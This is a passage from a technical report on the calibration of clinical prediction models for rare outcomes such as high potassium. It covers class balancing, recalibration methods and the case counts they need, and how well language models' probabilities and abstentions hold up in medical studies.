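Two datasets do not fit the theory at all. In a study of weekly low glucose in type 1 diabetes, balancing shifted the XGBoost model's intercept to about −1.0 instead of the expected −2.2. The unbalanced model had a slope of 0.96 and an intercept of −0.12, yet its Brier score was 0.138, well above the 0.087 expected from predicting the stated prevalence of 9.6% for everyone. A calibrated model cannot do worse than that baseline, so weeks with low glucose were probably more common in the test data than the stated prevalence suggests. The model of cardiovascular death in prediabetes had an intercept of −3.30 before any resampling, close to what balancing would produce, probably because the original training recipe, which Andersen's team kept, already weighted the classes.

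Andersen and colleagues tested only equal numbers of cases and non-cases, and they suggest that a milder ratio such as one to four might do less damage. The formula also gives a smaller distortion for that ratio, but at a prevalence of 2.44%, a one-to-four mix still multiplies the odds by ten.

### When balancing helps the ranking

Undersampling improved the ranking in one of the ten datasets, raising the AUROC of the intensive care glucose model from 0.88 to 0.91. The calibration slope also rose, from a poor 0.11 to 0.56. The dataset has about 68,000 low readings, so plenty of training data remained after undersampling removed 98% of the normal ones. Andersen and colleagues suggest that removing most of the normal readings let the trees split on more useful patterns.

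Along with the gain, the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118, more than six times the no-skill baseline, and the PR-AUC fell from 0.22 to 0.19. A hospital that wants alerts for a few patients would care more about the fall in PR-AUC, which depends mostly on the readings with the highest predictions. Recalibration could lower the Brier score, but it would not restore the ranking of those readings.

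Balancing also helps some weaker methods. Intharah and colleagues review a benchmark of 85 oversampling techniques on 104 datasets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUROC of a single decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881. The benchmark did not include a strong method such as gradient boosting, and later studies found little or no gain for strong methods. In the team's own comparison, SMOTE did not improve the AUROC of random forests or gradient boosting, and it worsened the Brier scores of both. Moving the cut-off on the unbalanced model gave a better trade-off between cases found and false alarms than SMOTE did.

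Their review also explains why the problem went unnoticed for so long. None of the 71 empirical studies they audited, nearly all of which proposed a new method, reported a measure of calibration. In an estimated 37% of applications, the researchers balanced the whole dataset before splitting off the test patients, which lets invented patients built from test cases slip into the training data. More than 20 studies of preterm birth lost their near-perfect scores when a re-analysis split the data first. Balancing before the split also hides miscalibration, because half the test patients are then cases, so a prediction of 50% for an average patient looks correct.

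### Too few cases

A model trained on unbalanced data can still be miscalibrated. Van den Goorbergh's unbalanced logistic regressions also had calibration slopes below 1 when they lacked a penalty on large weights. In a small sample, some measurements differ between cases and non-cases by chance. The model gives weight to these differences, so its predictions for new patients are too extreme. The number of cases matters far more here than the number of patients. A training set of 2,500 people with a 1% outcome has only about 25 cases.

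Balancing makes this worse. Oversampling repeats each of the 25 cases about 99 times, so the data contain many more case records, but they still describe only 25 people. Undersampling leaves 25 cases and 25 non-cases. Van den Goorbergh's team found that a standard logistic regression with 24 predictors often failed on such a sample, because some combination of predictors separated the two groups perfectly. When this happens, the weights grow without limit and every prediction approaches 0% or 100%. A ridge penalty, which keeps the weights small, prevented this failure.

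Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, explain mathematically why overfitting hurts the rarer group more. They treat cases and non-cases as two overlapping clouds of points, with many measurements per point, and consider a model that draws a flat boundary between the clouds. With enough measurements per patient, some boundary separates every training case from every training non-case, even though the clouds overlap. Training picks the boundary with the widest empty margin, and patients who would otherwise lie on the wrong side or near the boundary end up exactly at the edge of the margin.

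Fitting shifts only the training patients' scores, so new patients' scores overlap as the clouds do. In a simulation with 10,000 patients, 15% of them cases, and 4,000 measurements per patient, more than half of the training cases sat at the edge of the margin. The shift is larger for cases than for non-cases because there are fewer cases, so moving their scores worsens the overall fit only slightly. The boundary ends up too close to the cases, and new cases often fall on the wrong side.

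Lyu and colleagues also found that, after they moved the boundary so that cases and non-cases had equal error rates, the stated probabilities became more inflated as cases became rarer. This effect of rarity on calibration error comes from simulations, but they also show mathematically that the error shrinks with more patients per measurement.

This setting resembles the last step of an EHR foundation model, where a logistic regression turns a long list of numbers into a risk. BERT, an older language model that Lyu and colleagues used in one of their tests, turns each text into 768 numbers. If a hospital model also used 768 numbers per patient, that would exceed the 352 admissions with potassium above 7 in the Toronto data. But the clouds in the theory are idealised, and most hospital datasets have many more non-cases than measurements per patient, which makes perfect separation less likely.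 Lyu and colleagues find that the distortion is milder when the groups cannot be separated.

A Vietnamese study shows the combined effect of few cases and heavy balancing. Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, followed 572 patients, of whom 53 died. They used 31 predictors, or 1.7 deaths per predictor, and applied both SMOTE and class weights. All six of their models overestimated risk, with calibration intercepts from −1.00 to −1.91 and slopes as low as 0.21. Every model had a worse Brier score than predicting the average death rate for everyone. An older points-based score, GWTG-HF, had a Brier score 12% better than that baseline, and its AUROC of 0.817 was close to the best new model's 0.846.

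The test set contained only 13 deaths, so the figures for any one model are rough, but the error was in the same direction for all six models. Hoang and colleagues had planned a comparison with less balancing or none. Reducing the balancing, or recalibrating afterwards, improved the intercepts and Brier scores and left the ranking essentially unchanged.

### How recalibration works

Recalibration leaves the model unchanged and fits a function that converts its probabilities into new ones. Fitting this function requires patients with known outcomes who were not in the training data, because an overfitted model performs better on its training patients than on new ones. The methods differ mainly in how flexible the function is. In the table, p is the model's probability and L is its log-odds.

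| Method | New log-odds | Numbers to estimate | Cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept update | a + L | 1 | Predictions that are too extreme or too close to the average |
| Temperature scaling | L / T | 1 | Predictions that are too high or too low overall |
| Logistic recalibration (Platt scaling) | a + bL | 2 | Errors that change direction or size along the scale |
| Beta calibration | c + a ln p − d ln(1 − p) | 3 | Irregular errors in the middle of the range |
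| Isotonic regression | a staircase that never goes down | as many steps as the data support | Errors in a wrong ranking |

The intercept update adds one number to every patient's log-odds, chosen so that the average prediction matches the observed rate. This suits random resampling, which shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount. Van den Goorbergh's team estimated the number from the original, unbalanced training patients, and the median calibration intercepts returned to between −0.07 and 0.03. The update failed only on the small undersampled datasets where the logistic regression itself had failed. Using the training patients was acceptable because the shift came from balancing, not overfitting. The update does not correct a bad calibration slope.

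Temperature scaling, a popular method for neural networks, divides the log-odds by a number T. When T is above 1, this pulls extreme predictions towards 50%. The method is unsuitable for a model trained on resampled data. If resampling gave the model equal numbers of patients with and without the abnormality, it predicts a 50% risk for an average patient. That is a log-odds of 0, which remains 0 whatever the value of T, so the prediction stays at 50% even if the true risk is 2.4%.

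Logistic recalibration estimates an intercept and a slope, so it corrects both the overall level and the spread of the predicted risks. Model B has a slope of 0.5, and recalibration would bring the 1.2% risk it gave a patient with high potassium back to 10%. The method works if the calibration curve is a straight line on the log-odds scale. If a model is right at low risks but overstates high ones, a single straight line can't fit both ranges well.

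Beta calibration can correct low and high predictions differently. It has separate coefficients, a on ln p and d on −ln(1 − p), and is the same as logistic recalibration when the two are equal. For a rare outcome, ln(1 − p) is almost zero for nearly everyone, so the estimate of d, and with it the extra flexibility, depends on the few patients with high predictions.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher prediction should never mean a lower risk. It puts the patients in order of predicted risk and starts with each patient's own outcome, 0 or 1. Wherever a group has a higher rate than the group above it, the two merge and take their average, and this continues until the rates never fall. Applied to the ten invented patients with potassium tests, it produces three steps:

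| Patients, from lowest to highest prediction | High potassium | Recalibrated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 8 | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| 7, 6, 5, 4 | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 of 3 | 67% |

Ten patients are far too few, but isotonic regression would produce the 0% in a large sample too, because it assigns a risk of exactly zero to everyone whose prediction is below that of the lowest-ranked case. It can therefore create confident errors of its own. A developer can set a minimum risk instead. If 5,000 patients include no cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/5,000, or 0.06%, by a common rule of thumb.

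*Deep learning model calibration for improving performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification* compared several recalibration methods on medical image datasets in which the researchers had varied the share of diseased patients. The best method differed between datasets, so a developer has to test more than one. For a rare outcome, though, there are often too few cases to use the flexible methods.

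### How many cases recalibration needs

The precision of the intercept update depends on a simple sum. Its standard error is about

1 / √(sum of p(1 − p) over all patients)

When risks are low, p(1 − p) is close to p, so the sum is close to the expected number of cases. For the 10,000 invented patients, the sum is 176, compared with 240 cases. The table shows how precisely developers could recalibrate a model with samples of different sizes from that population, if the model was already calibrated.

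| Patients | Cases | Possible error in everyone's odds after an intercept update | 95% range for the estimated slope (true slope 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 1.6-fold either way | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| 4,000 | 96 | 1.3-fold | 0.87 to 1.13 |
| 10,000 | 240 | 1.2-fold | 0.92 to 1.08 |

With 24 cases, recalibration is well worth doing if the model overstates the odds forty-fold, because the 1.6-fold error that may remain is much smaller. If the model is already nearly right, recalibration may add more error than it removes. The Toronto test set had about 50 cases of potassium above 7, and with that many, even an intercept update would leave a possible error of at least 1.3-fold in the odds.

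Isotonic regression needs far more cases, because the height of each step is the observed rate in one group of patients, and even 50 cases in a group leave that rate uncertain. For a 1% outcome, the hospital may have only 50 cases in total, and these would be divided among all the steps.

### Averaging several models

An ensemble reduces overfitting directly by averaging the predictions of several models, trained on different samples of the patients or from different random starting points. Suppose three models give the same patient risks of 0.2%, 1% and 15%. The average is 5.4%, and the disagreement is a sign that the data contain little information about this patient. Averaging doesn't require a separate group of patients for fitting, so it suits small datasets.

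Averaging several models cannot remove an error they all share. If the developer balanced the data for each model, each overstates the odds of the rare outcome, and so does the average. Averaging does not guarantee a good calibration slope either. Random forests, which average many trees, had a slope of 1.09 in the Vietnamese heart failure study but 0.11 in the intensive care glucose data. A developer should therefore check the averaged prediction and, if there are enough cases, recalibrate it.

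### A large repair with a flaw

In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) report that recalibration greatly improved their models' predictions. The models use a patient's record to predict whether an antibiotic will work against an infection, one to three days before laboratory results are available. The data came from four American medical centres and included 7.5 million results, each for one antibiotic and one culture. In one part of the study, the team trained 24 models on Stanford patients and tested them on later ones. The raw predictions were overconfident, but isotonic recalibration lowered the median ECE from 0.32 to 0.014 and the median Brier score from 0.227 to 0.115.

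Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues were right to fit isotonic regression and beta calibration on validation patients. But for each model, they then chose whichever of the recalibrated or raw predictions had the lowest ECE in the test set, and reported that same ECE. This makes the reported figures optimistic, as they acknowledge.

The flaw probably explains little of the improvement. The team did not fit the curves to the test patients, and choosing the best of three options can't reduce an error from 0.32 to 0.014 unless at least one option was already very good. But the true error is probably somewhat above 0.014. The team could have avoided the problem by choosing the method with cross-validation within the validation patients and using the test patients only once.

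The study also provides little evidence about rare outcomes. About 80% of the results showed that the antibiotic would work, so the validation data had plenty of results of both kinds. That was enough for isotonic regression to fit a detailed step function, which it could not do for a hospital with only 50 cases of severe hyperkalaemia. The study's web tool uses the odds-shift formula to adjust a prediction to another hospital's resistance rate. In a test on hospitals left out of training, this adjustment lowered the ECE in 15 of 20 comparisons.

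### What recalibration cannot repair

Carriero's team found that recalibration did not always correct the miscalibration that balancing had caused. One reason is that every recalibration method uses only the model's prediction, so patients with the same prediction get the same new risk. In the earlier example, recalibration would leave patients with and without kidney disease at the same 10%, although their true risks were 18% and 2%. Giving these two groups different risks would require a better model.

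Balancing can create errors of this kind by damaging the ranking. Andersen and colleagues trained AutoGluon, a system that combines several types of model, to detect undiagnosed diabetes. SMOTE cut its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.73 and its calibration slope from 0.98 to 0.17. Recalibration could repair the slope but not the ranking. In the prediabetes data, which contained fewer than 200 cardiovascular deaths, undersampling lowered the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.65 and SMOTE lowered it to 0.62.

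Van den Goorbergh and colleagues conclude that balancing followed by recalibration is worth the effort only if balancing improves how the model ranks patients. For most strong models it does not, so a developer who trains on the unaltered data and lowers the cut-off gets the same alerts without having to recalibrate. Low blood glucose was an exception, so balancing is still worth testing in very large datasets, as long as the developer compares the recalibrated model with one trained on the unaltered data, using separate patients.

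### Models that represent uncertainty directly

Another approach is to build the uncertainty into the model. An ordinary EHR foundation model condenses each patient's history into one list of numbers, whether the record covers ten years or one blood test. Zhou, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Foundation Models for Clinical Data*, instead have the network produce a range of plausible lists, described by an average and a spread. The spread should be wider for patients with sparser records.

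The method draws several lists from this range, calculates a risk from each and averages the risks. Suppose a new patient has had only one blood test, and four draws give risks of high potassium of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 20%. The average is 5.9%. An ordinary model would use a single list and might report 1%, so the average is less likely to be a confident error. During training, the network processes incomplete versions of the same patient's record, with some types of data or periods of time hidden, and is penalized if the ranges for two versions are inconsistent.

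Zhou and colleagues report better calibration than strong competing models on a variety of clinical tasks. But the network has to learn the spread from data and can get it wrong, for instance by assigning every patient so much uncertainty that training becomes easy. To prevent this, they penalize spreads outside set limits. They also train the final predictions to reduce the ECE or apply temperature scaling. Neither step works well for a rare abnormality, because the ECE can be very low even when the highest predictions have large errors, and temperature scaling cannot correct risks that are too high overall.

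## Can language models give trustworthy probabilities from a patient's record?

A language model can read a patient's record as text and answer questions about it without any training on that hospital's patients. But the probabilities it gives for a rare outcome are usually badly miscalibrated until someone fits them to real outcomes. This can happen even when the model is well calibrated on medical exam questions, because confidence in an answer is different from a patient's risk.

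### Four ways to get a probability

Suppose a hospital asks a language model to predict from a patient's record whether the next potassium result will be above 5.5 mmol/L. The simplest way to get a probability is to ask the model for a percentage, but these stated numbers tend to be coarse and too high. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Xiong and colleagues that models mostly state confidence in their answers between 80% and 100%, and mostly in multiples of 5. A model that stated risks in the same multiples would have to give 0% or 5% to a patient whose true risk is 2.4%.

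Developers can instead read the probability of the answer token. Before a model produces a token, it computes a score ℓ for each candidate. If the answer must be Yes or No, the probability of Yes is

P(Yes) = e^(ℓ_yes) / (e^(ℓ_yes) + e^(ℓ_no))

For a model to give a risk of 2%, its score for No has to be 3.9 higher than its score for Yes. Training on text does not set that gap according to how often patients have high potassium. *ViSTA* (2026), which tested models on charts of patients' measurements, explains that a model's general preference for one answer over another can produce extreme probabilities. Some commercial models, including GPT-5, do not give users these token probabilities.

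Another way to get a probability is to ask the model the same question several times and calculate the share of Yes answers. This works with any model that varies its output, but it needs many answers when the outcome is rare. If a model answered Yes 2% of the time for a patient, five answers would all be No in about 90% of attempts, giving an estimated risk of 0%. Agreement between answers also measures only how consistent the model is, since a model that always answers No is perfectly consistent even for patients with high potassium.

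Finally, developers can train a small classifier on the language model's internal representations, as they do with an EHR foundation model. Of these methods, only this one uses real outcomes from the start, so it can learn how common the abnormality is. Like any trained model, it can still fail, mainly because of too few cases or artificially balanced training data.

Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, turned each patient's record into a plain list of events and gave it to two versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Across the 15 EHRSHOT tasks, a logistic regression trained on the model's internal numbers had an average AUROC of 0.769, the same as the Stanford foundation model, while the probabilities of the Yes and No tokens averaged 0.611.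 The gap is in how well the two methods rank patients, so recalibration would not close it.

Classifiers trained for a specific task can also be better calibrated than large language models. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) tested whether models could spot errors in scan reports. The token probabilities of Qwen3-32B, Llama3.3-70B and Gemma3-27B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.085, 0.137 and 0.185, respectively. Most of the smaller networks trained for the task had an ECE of about 0.03, although the smallest had 0.165.

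### Confidence in an answer and risk of an outcome

On an exam question, a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. Suppose a model answers No for all 10,000 invented patients, each time with 97.6% confidence. It is right for 97.6% of them, so it is perfectly calibrated by the standard of question answering. But it has given every patient the same 2.4% risk of high potassium and missed all 240 cases.

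The same error in a stated probability also matters more when the outcome is rare. If a model is right on 75% of exam questions and its confidence is off by four percentage points, few users would notice. Overestimating a 2% risk by four points makes it look three times as high. The share of patients with high potassium varies between hospitals, unlike the answer to an exam question, and a single patient's record does not contain it.

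Lee, Sha and colleagues ran the clearest test of this difference in *MedJev* (October 2026). They adapted a 9-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3.5 that returns answer probabilities in one step, without writing any text. On four sets of medical questions and diagnostic cases, its accuracy was as high as 80%, and its ECE was between 0.028 and 0.063 on three of them. The researchers then gave the same model MIMIC-IV records from each patient's first 24 hours after admission and asked whether the patient would die in hospital. It ranked patients very well, with an AUROC of 0.926 against 0.902 for a gradient boosting model trained on the task. But its ECE was 0.286, meaning its predicted risks differed from the observed death rates by about 29 percentage points on average.

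Lee and colleagues corrected this with a two-parameter recalibration on 50 to 200 labelled patients, and the ECE fell to 0.007. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the high predictions are right. If 2% of patients die, predicting 0% for everyone would have an ECE of only 0.02. At that death rate, 200 patients include about four deaths, and an intercept estimated from so few could leave everyone's odds wrong by a factor of almost three. The model's good ranking of patients may also be overstated, because the researchers had adapted the model on clinical notes from the same hospital database.

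### Looking up facts in Finnish records

In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested models on finding facts in real patient records, not on making predictions. They asked 1,664 questions about 183 patients seen for breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment, such as what type of tumour a patient had or whether the patient had drug treatment before surgery. A cancer specialist had already found the answers in the records, which were mostly in Finnish.

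In the multiple-choice version, two open-weight models from 2024 were almost equally accurate but differed in calibration.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | ECE if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.7% | 83.4% | 0.123 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.0% | 98.8% | 0.039 | 0.050 |

The third and fifth columns follow from the accuracy and average error that Saukkoriipi and colleagues report. Llama-3.1-70B was underconfident, which would lead doctors to spend time on unnecessary checks. Llama-3.3-70B was slightly overconfident. Its ECE was clearly better, but it was nearly certain of almost every answer, and a model that gave every answer 100% confidence would have had almost as low an ECE. One answer in 20 was wrong, but a doctor who checked only the low-confidence answers would find few to check and could miss these errors.

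The specialist reviewed the free-text answers from Llama-3.1-70B that an automatic grader had marked wrong, and found a clinically significant error in 48 of them, or 2.9% of all the model's answers.

These results are useful for a hospital that wants to search its records. They are not evidence about predicting risk, because the answer to each question was already in the record, except where the correct answer was that the information was missing. Predicting risk means estimating something that is not yet known, such as a potassium result that the laboratory has not yet produced.

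### Warnings and missing answers

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether models become less confident when clinical information is incomplete, using 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In the first experiment, the researchers left each question unchanged but added one of three increasingly strong warnings that details might be missing or ambiguous. In the second, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They counted a wrong answer as unsafe when the model stated more than about 80% confidence in it.

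| Model | Accuracy, no warning | Confidence, no warning → strongest | Unsafe errors, no warning → strongest | Abstained, correct option deleted | Unsafe errors, correct option deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% → 79.8% | 3.4% → 2.8% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% → 89.5% | 18.0% → 13.0% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% → 86.0% | 24.8% → 16.2% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
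| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0% | 90.8% → 89.5% | 22.2% → 21.2% | 15.6% | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% → 97.1% | 49.8% → 49.2% | 23.8% | 76.0% |

The warnings barely changed the models' confidence. They removed no information and hardly changed accuracy, so a calibrated model's confidence should not have fallen much either. Tahermazandarani and colleagues are therefore too harsh in interpreting the result as a failure to respond to uncertainty. The clearer problem is that four of the five models were overconfident from the start, including Mistral-7B, which was almost always certain but right only half the time.

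Deleting the correct option had a much larger effect. Every model chose a wrong option more often than it abstained. GPT-5 abstained less often than GPT-4o, but its average confidence fell to 69%, so it made the fewest unsafe errors. LLaMA-3-8B's average confidence rose to 97%. The test may exaggerate the failure to abstain, because the questions were still complete. A model that had worked out the deleted answer might reasonably reject the claim that there was not enough information to find it.

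After the deletion, the proprietary models made fewer unsafe errors than the open-weight ones, but one of them, GPT-5, abstained less often than the open-weight Mistral-7B. The comparison is weak evidence about open-weight models in general, because the team tested only two, both small models from 2024 with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

The same experiment shows that a model's probability can depend heavily on how it is obtained. After the deletion, LLaMA-3-8B stated an average confidence of 97%, while the average probability of its answer token was 28%, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Mistral-7B's figures were 99.8% and 66%. GPT-4o's were close, at 86% and 88%, but both were far too high for questions with no correct diagnosis to choose, so agreement between the two measures isn't evidence that either is calibrated.

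*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested open and proprietary models on medical multiple-choice questions. It found that adding an explicit option to abstain made models abstain more safely, while using larger models or more elaborate prompts helped little.

### Recent models predicting from patient data

Studies of more recent models have found similar results for predictions about a patient's future. *TRIAGE* (June 2026) tested models on irregularly timed patient measurements from five benchmarks. GPT-5.1, with no training on the task, performed much worse than GRU-D, a small network designed for measurements with gaps. Its PR-AUC was 7 points lower on one benchmark and 47 points lower on another. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had an average ECE of 0.239.

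The researchers then trained their own language model on the task. After training on worked examples, its average ECE across five benchmarks was 0.180. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of showing them, lowered the average to 0.038. Language models can therefore give much better probabilities after training on outcomes, but this average can't show how well the model is calibrated for any one rare outcome.

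*Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-Sol, the most recent large commercial model in these studies. The model was given short written summaries of data from patients with one of five types of cancer and asked how long each patient would survive. The paper compared its predictions with those of random survival forests, tree-based models trained on past patients, in two groups of American patients. For prostate cancer in one group, GPT-5.6-Sol's average error was 5.5 years, compared with 6.6 for the forest. In most of the other comparisons the forest was more accurate, often by a modest margin.

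GPT-5.6-Sol was worse at ranking patients by risk for every cancer in both groups. It also failed at least eight of ten calibration tests, which checked whether deaths occurred as often as each patient's predicted survival curve implied. For example, about a tenth of patients should die during the period in which their predicted chance of survival falls from 100% to 90%. According to the paper's results section, GPT-5.6-Sol failed for every cancer in both groups, but according to the discussion, it passed for two cancers in one group. It underestimated survival more over longer periods.

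Zambrano Chaves and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6-Sol three times on the same patients. A patient's predicted survival typically varied by only 0.23 years between runs. The predictions were still miscalibrated, so the agreement between runs would have falsely reassured doctors.

### Potassium and platelets in EHRSHOT

The study closest to this report's running cases is older. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Clinical Outcome Predictions with (Large) Language Models*, predicted ten EHRSHOT outcomes, including high potassium and low platelets. In one part, they trained a small network on the output of the Stanford foundation model and compared several ways of reducing errors in the probabilities:

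- The ensemble consists of five networks.
- Monte Carlo dropout uses one network, switches off random parts of it during several repeat predictions, and averages the results.
- Multi-task training teaches one network to predict all five laboratory abnormalities.

They measured the ECE and the log loss, which is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and confident errors raise the log loss sharply. The last row of the table is a calculation from their figures, not one of their methods.

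| Method | Log loss, potassium | ECE, potassium | Log loss, platelets | ECE, platelets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.694 | 0.481 | 0.694 | 0.486 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.693 | 0.481 | 0.694 | 0.486 |
| Ensemble | 0.177 | 0.025 | 0.136 | 0.018 |
| Multi-task network | 0.169 | 0.025 | 0.153 | 0.020 |
| Multi-task ensemble | 0.120 | 0.016 | 0.095 | 0.011 |
| Prevalence for everyone | 0.094 | 0 | 0.073 | 0 |

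The comparison between the ensemble and the single network is misleading, because the large drop in error probably comes from replacing a failed network, with averaging adding much less. A model that predicts 50% for everyone has a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693, which is almost exactly what the single network had, so it had apparently learned nothing about these two outcomes. Averaging five such networks would still give 50%, so most of the networks in the ensemble must have trained properly.

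If every prediction was 50% and the average gap was 48.1 points, about 1.9% of the potassium results were high. Giving every patient a 1.9% risk would have a log loss of 0.094, better than any of Chen and colleagues' methods. So even the best ensemble, whose ECE of 0.016 looks excellent, gave less accurate probabilities for high potassium than assigning every patient the same risk.

The same calculation gives a prevalence of 1.4% for low platelets, but Hegselmann and colleagues list 13.7% of platelet results as low in the original version of the benchmark. They list only 0.85% of glucose results as low, yet Chen and colleagues' scores for low glucose are much too poor for such a rare outcome. The platelet and glucose rows may have been swapped, so the platelet results should be treated as weak evidence.

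In the other part of the study, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each yes-or-no question about a patient five times. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the answers, which is zero when all five agree and highest when they split three to two. They tested whether low entropy predicted a correct answer. For the laboratory tasks, they used only 100 records, selected so that each abnormality occurred at least 12 times.

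GPT-4's answers had AUROCs far below the 0.5 of random guessing for high potassium (0.25), low platelets (0.29), low sodium and anaemia. Rankings that are this consistently backwards contain real information about the outcomes, so a mistake in matching answers to outcomes is a plausible explanation. GPT-4's entropy did little better than chance at identifying its correct answers (0.51 for potassium and 0.55 for platelets). Pooling the answers of both models raised these figures to 0.85 and 0.64. Even if these figures are right, entropy only helps a doctor decide which answers to trust and does not give the patient's risk.

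### Aligning uncertainty with observed risk

Clinical Uncertainty Risk Alignment (CURA) is a way to train a clinical language model so that its uncertainty matches real outcomes. In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on hospital discharge summaries to predict an outcome. They then froze it, trained 32 small classifiers on its internal representations, and averaged their predictions. Two additions to the training objective are meant to improve calibration. The first penalises the classifiers for confident wrong predictions. The second finds the 100 or 200 past patients with the most similar summaries and pulls the prediction towards the share of them who had the outcome. If 6 of 200 similar patients died, it pulls the predicted risk of death towards 3%.

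The team tested CURA on MIMIC-IV with three models older than the current generation of large language models. These are the results for BioGPT, a 2022 model trained on biomedical papers. The last column is calculated from the prevalence.

| Outcome | Prevalence | Log loss, ordinary training | Log loss, CURA | Log loss, prevalence for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of discharge | 0.88% | 0.120 | 0.075 | 0.050 |
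| Death within 30 days of discharge | 2.87% | 0.231 | 0.146 | 0.130 |
| Death in hospital | 1.71% | 0.175 | 0.124 | 0.087 |
| More than a day in intensive care | 2.50% | 0.350 | 0.288 | 0.117 |
| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.74% | 0.085 | 0.056 | 0.044 |

CURA improved the log loss for every outcome without harming the ranking of patients, and the AUROC for death within 7 days rose from 0.85 to 0.89. But for all five outcomes, predicting the prevalence for every patient would still have given a lower log loss. This is probably because Wang and colleagues kept class weights in both stages of training, which inflates the predicted odds of a rare outcome. Pulling predictions towards the observed rate among similar patients could counteract this, but they gave that term a weight of only 0.01. They did not recalibrate the finished model, which would be the obvious next step because it ranks patients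 well.

Wang and colleagues also report that CURA reduced false reassurance in four of the five tasks. They define this as the share of patients with the outcome for whom the model gave both a risk below 10% and an uncertainty score below 0.1. The uncertainty score depends only on the predicted risk and falls below 0.1 when that risk is under about 1.3%, so the measure is the share of patients with the outcome whose predicted risk was under about 1.3%.

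This score is based only on patients with the outcome, so it improves when a model overstates everyone's risk and can even fall to zero. Analysts should therefore also compare expected and observed deaths among patients with low predictions.

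## When should a model decline to give an answer?

A model should withhold its prediction when a patient's risk could lie on either side of the threshold for acting and a clinician or a blood test can settle the question better. The most common rule withholds predictions close to 50%. For a rare abnormality, that rule fails to catch the most dangerous mistakes, because patients whose abnormality the model misses usually have a predicted risk near zero. Newer methods can guarantee an error rate, but the guarantee may not hold for patients with the abnormality unless the hospital sets it separately for them.

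### How selective prediction works

Selective prediction needs an uncertainty score and a cut-off. The usual score is the entropy of the prediction:

H = −p̂ ln p̂ − (1 − p̂) ln(1 − p̂)

Entropy is highest, at 0.69, when the predicted risk is 50%. It falls to 0.33 at a risk of 10% and 0.03 at 0.5%. If a patient's entropy is above the cut-off, the model gives no prediction and a clinician assesses the patient. With a lower cut-off, fewer patients get a prediction, but those predictions should be more accurate.

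The calibrated model for the 10,000 invented patients illustrates the trade-off. If it answers "high potassium" only for risks above 50%, it answers "normal" for everyone.

| Patients withheld | High potassium among them | Patients who get an answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 240 (2.4%) |
| 500 | 160 | 9,500 | 80 (0.8%) |
| 1,000 | 185 | 9,000 | 55 (0.6%) |
| 3,000 | 225 | 7,000 | 15 (0.2%) |

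Withholding the 500 most uncertain predictions sends two-thirds of the cases to clinicians. The next 2,500 patients include only 65 more cases, so the hospital has to decide how much staff time those 65 cases are worth.

### Confident errors are never referred

The entropy cut-off can't detect confident errors. If a patient with high potassium has a predicted risk of 0.5%, the entropy is 0.03, so the prediction ranks among the model's most certain. Even the calibrated model gives 15 patients with high potassium a risk of 0.5% or less, and they would not be referred under any cut-off that saves clinicians most of the work.

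Miscalibration makes this much worse. If the hospital withholds every prediction between 10% and 90%, the calibrated model refers 500 patients, including 160 of the 240 cases. The deflated model never predicts more than 2.4%, so it refers nobody, and all 240 cases get a reassuring answer.

### Selective prediction in intensive care

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification*, tested this kind of rule on 25 conditions in intensive care patients from MIMIC. Their main model, MedFuse, combines a patient's record with a chest X-ray. They withheld the highest-entropy predictions at a range of cut-offs, measured the AUROC for the remaining patients each time, and summarised the results as a "selective AUROC". If the withheld predictions had been the model's worst, the selective AUROC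 would have been higher than the ordinary AUROC.

| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC | ECE (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.08 |
| MedFuse with temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 1.97 |
| MedFuse with more weight on rare cases | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.88 |

Withholding answers made the ranking worse. The same happened with two other models that combined records and X-rays, and with models that used only one of the two.

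Temperature scaling could hardly have helped, because it doesn't change how predictions rank by their distance from 50%. If the model withholds predictions for the same share of patients, it withholds them for the same people as before.

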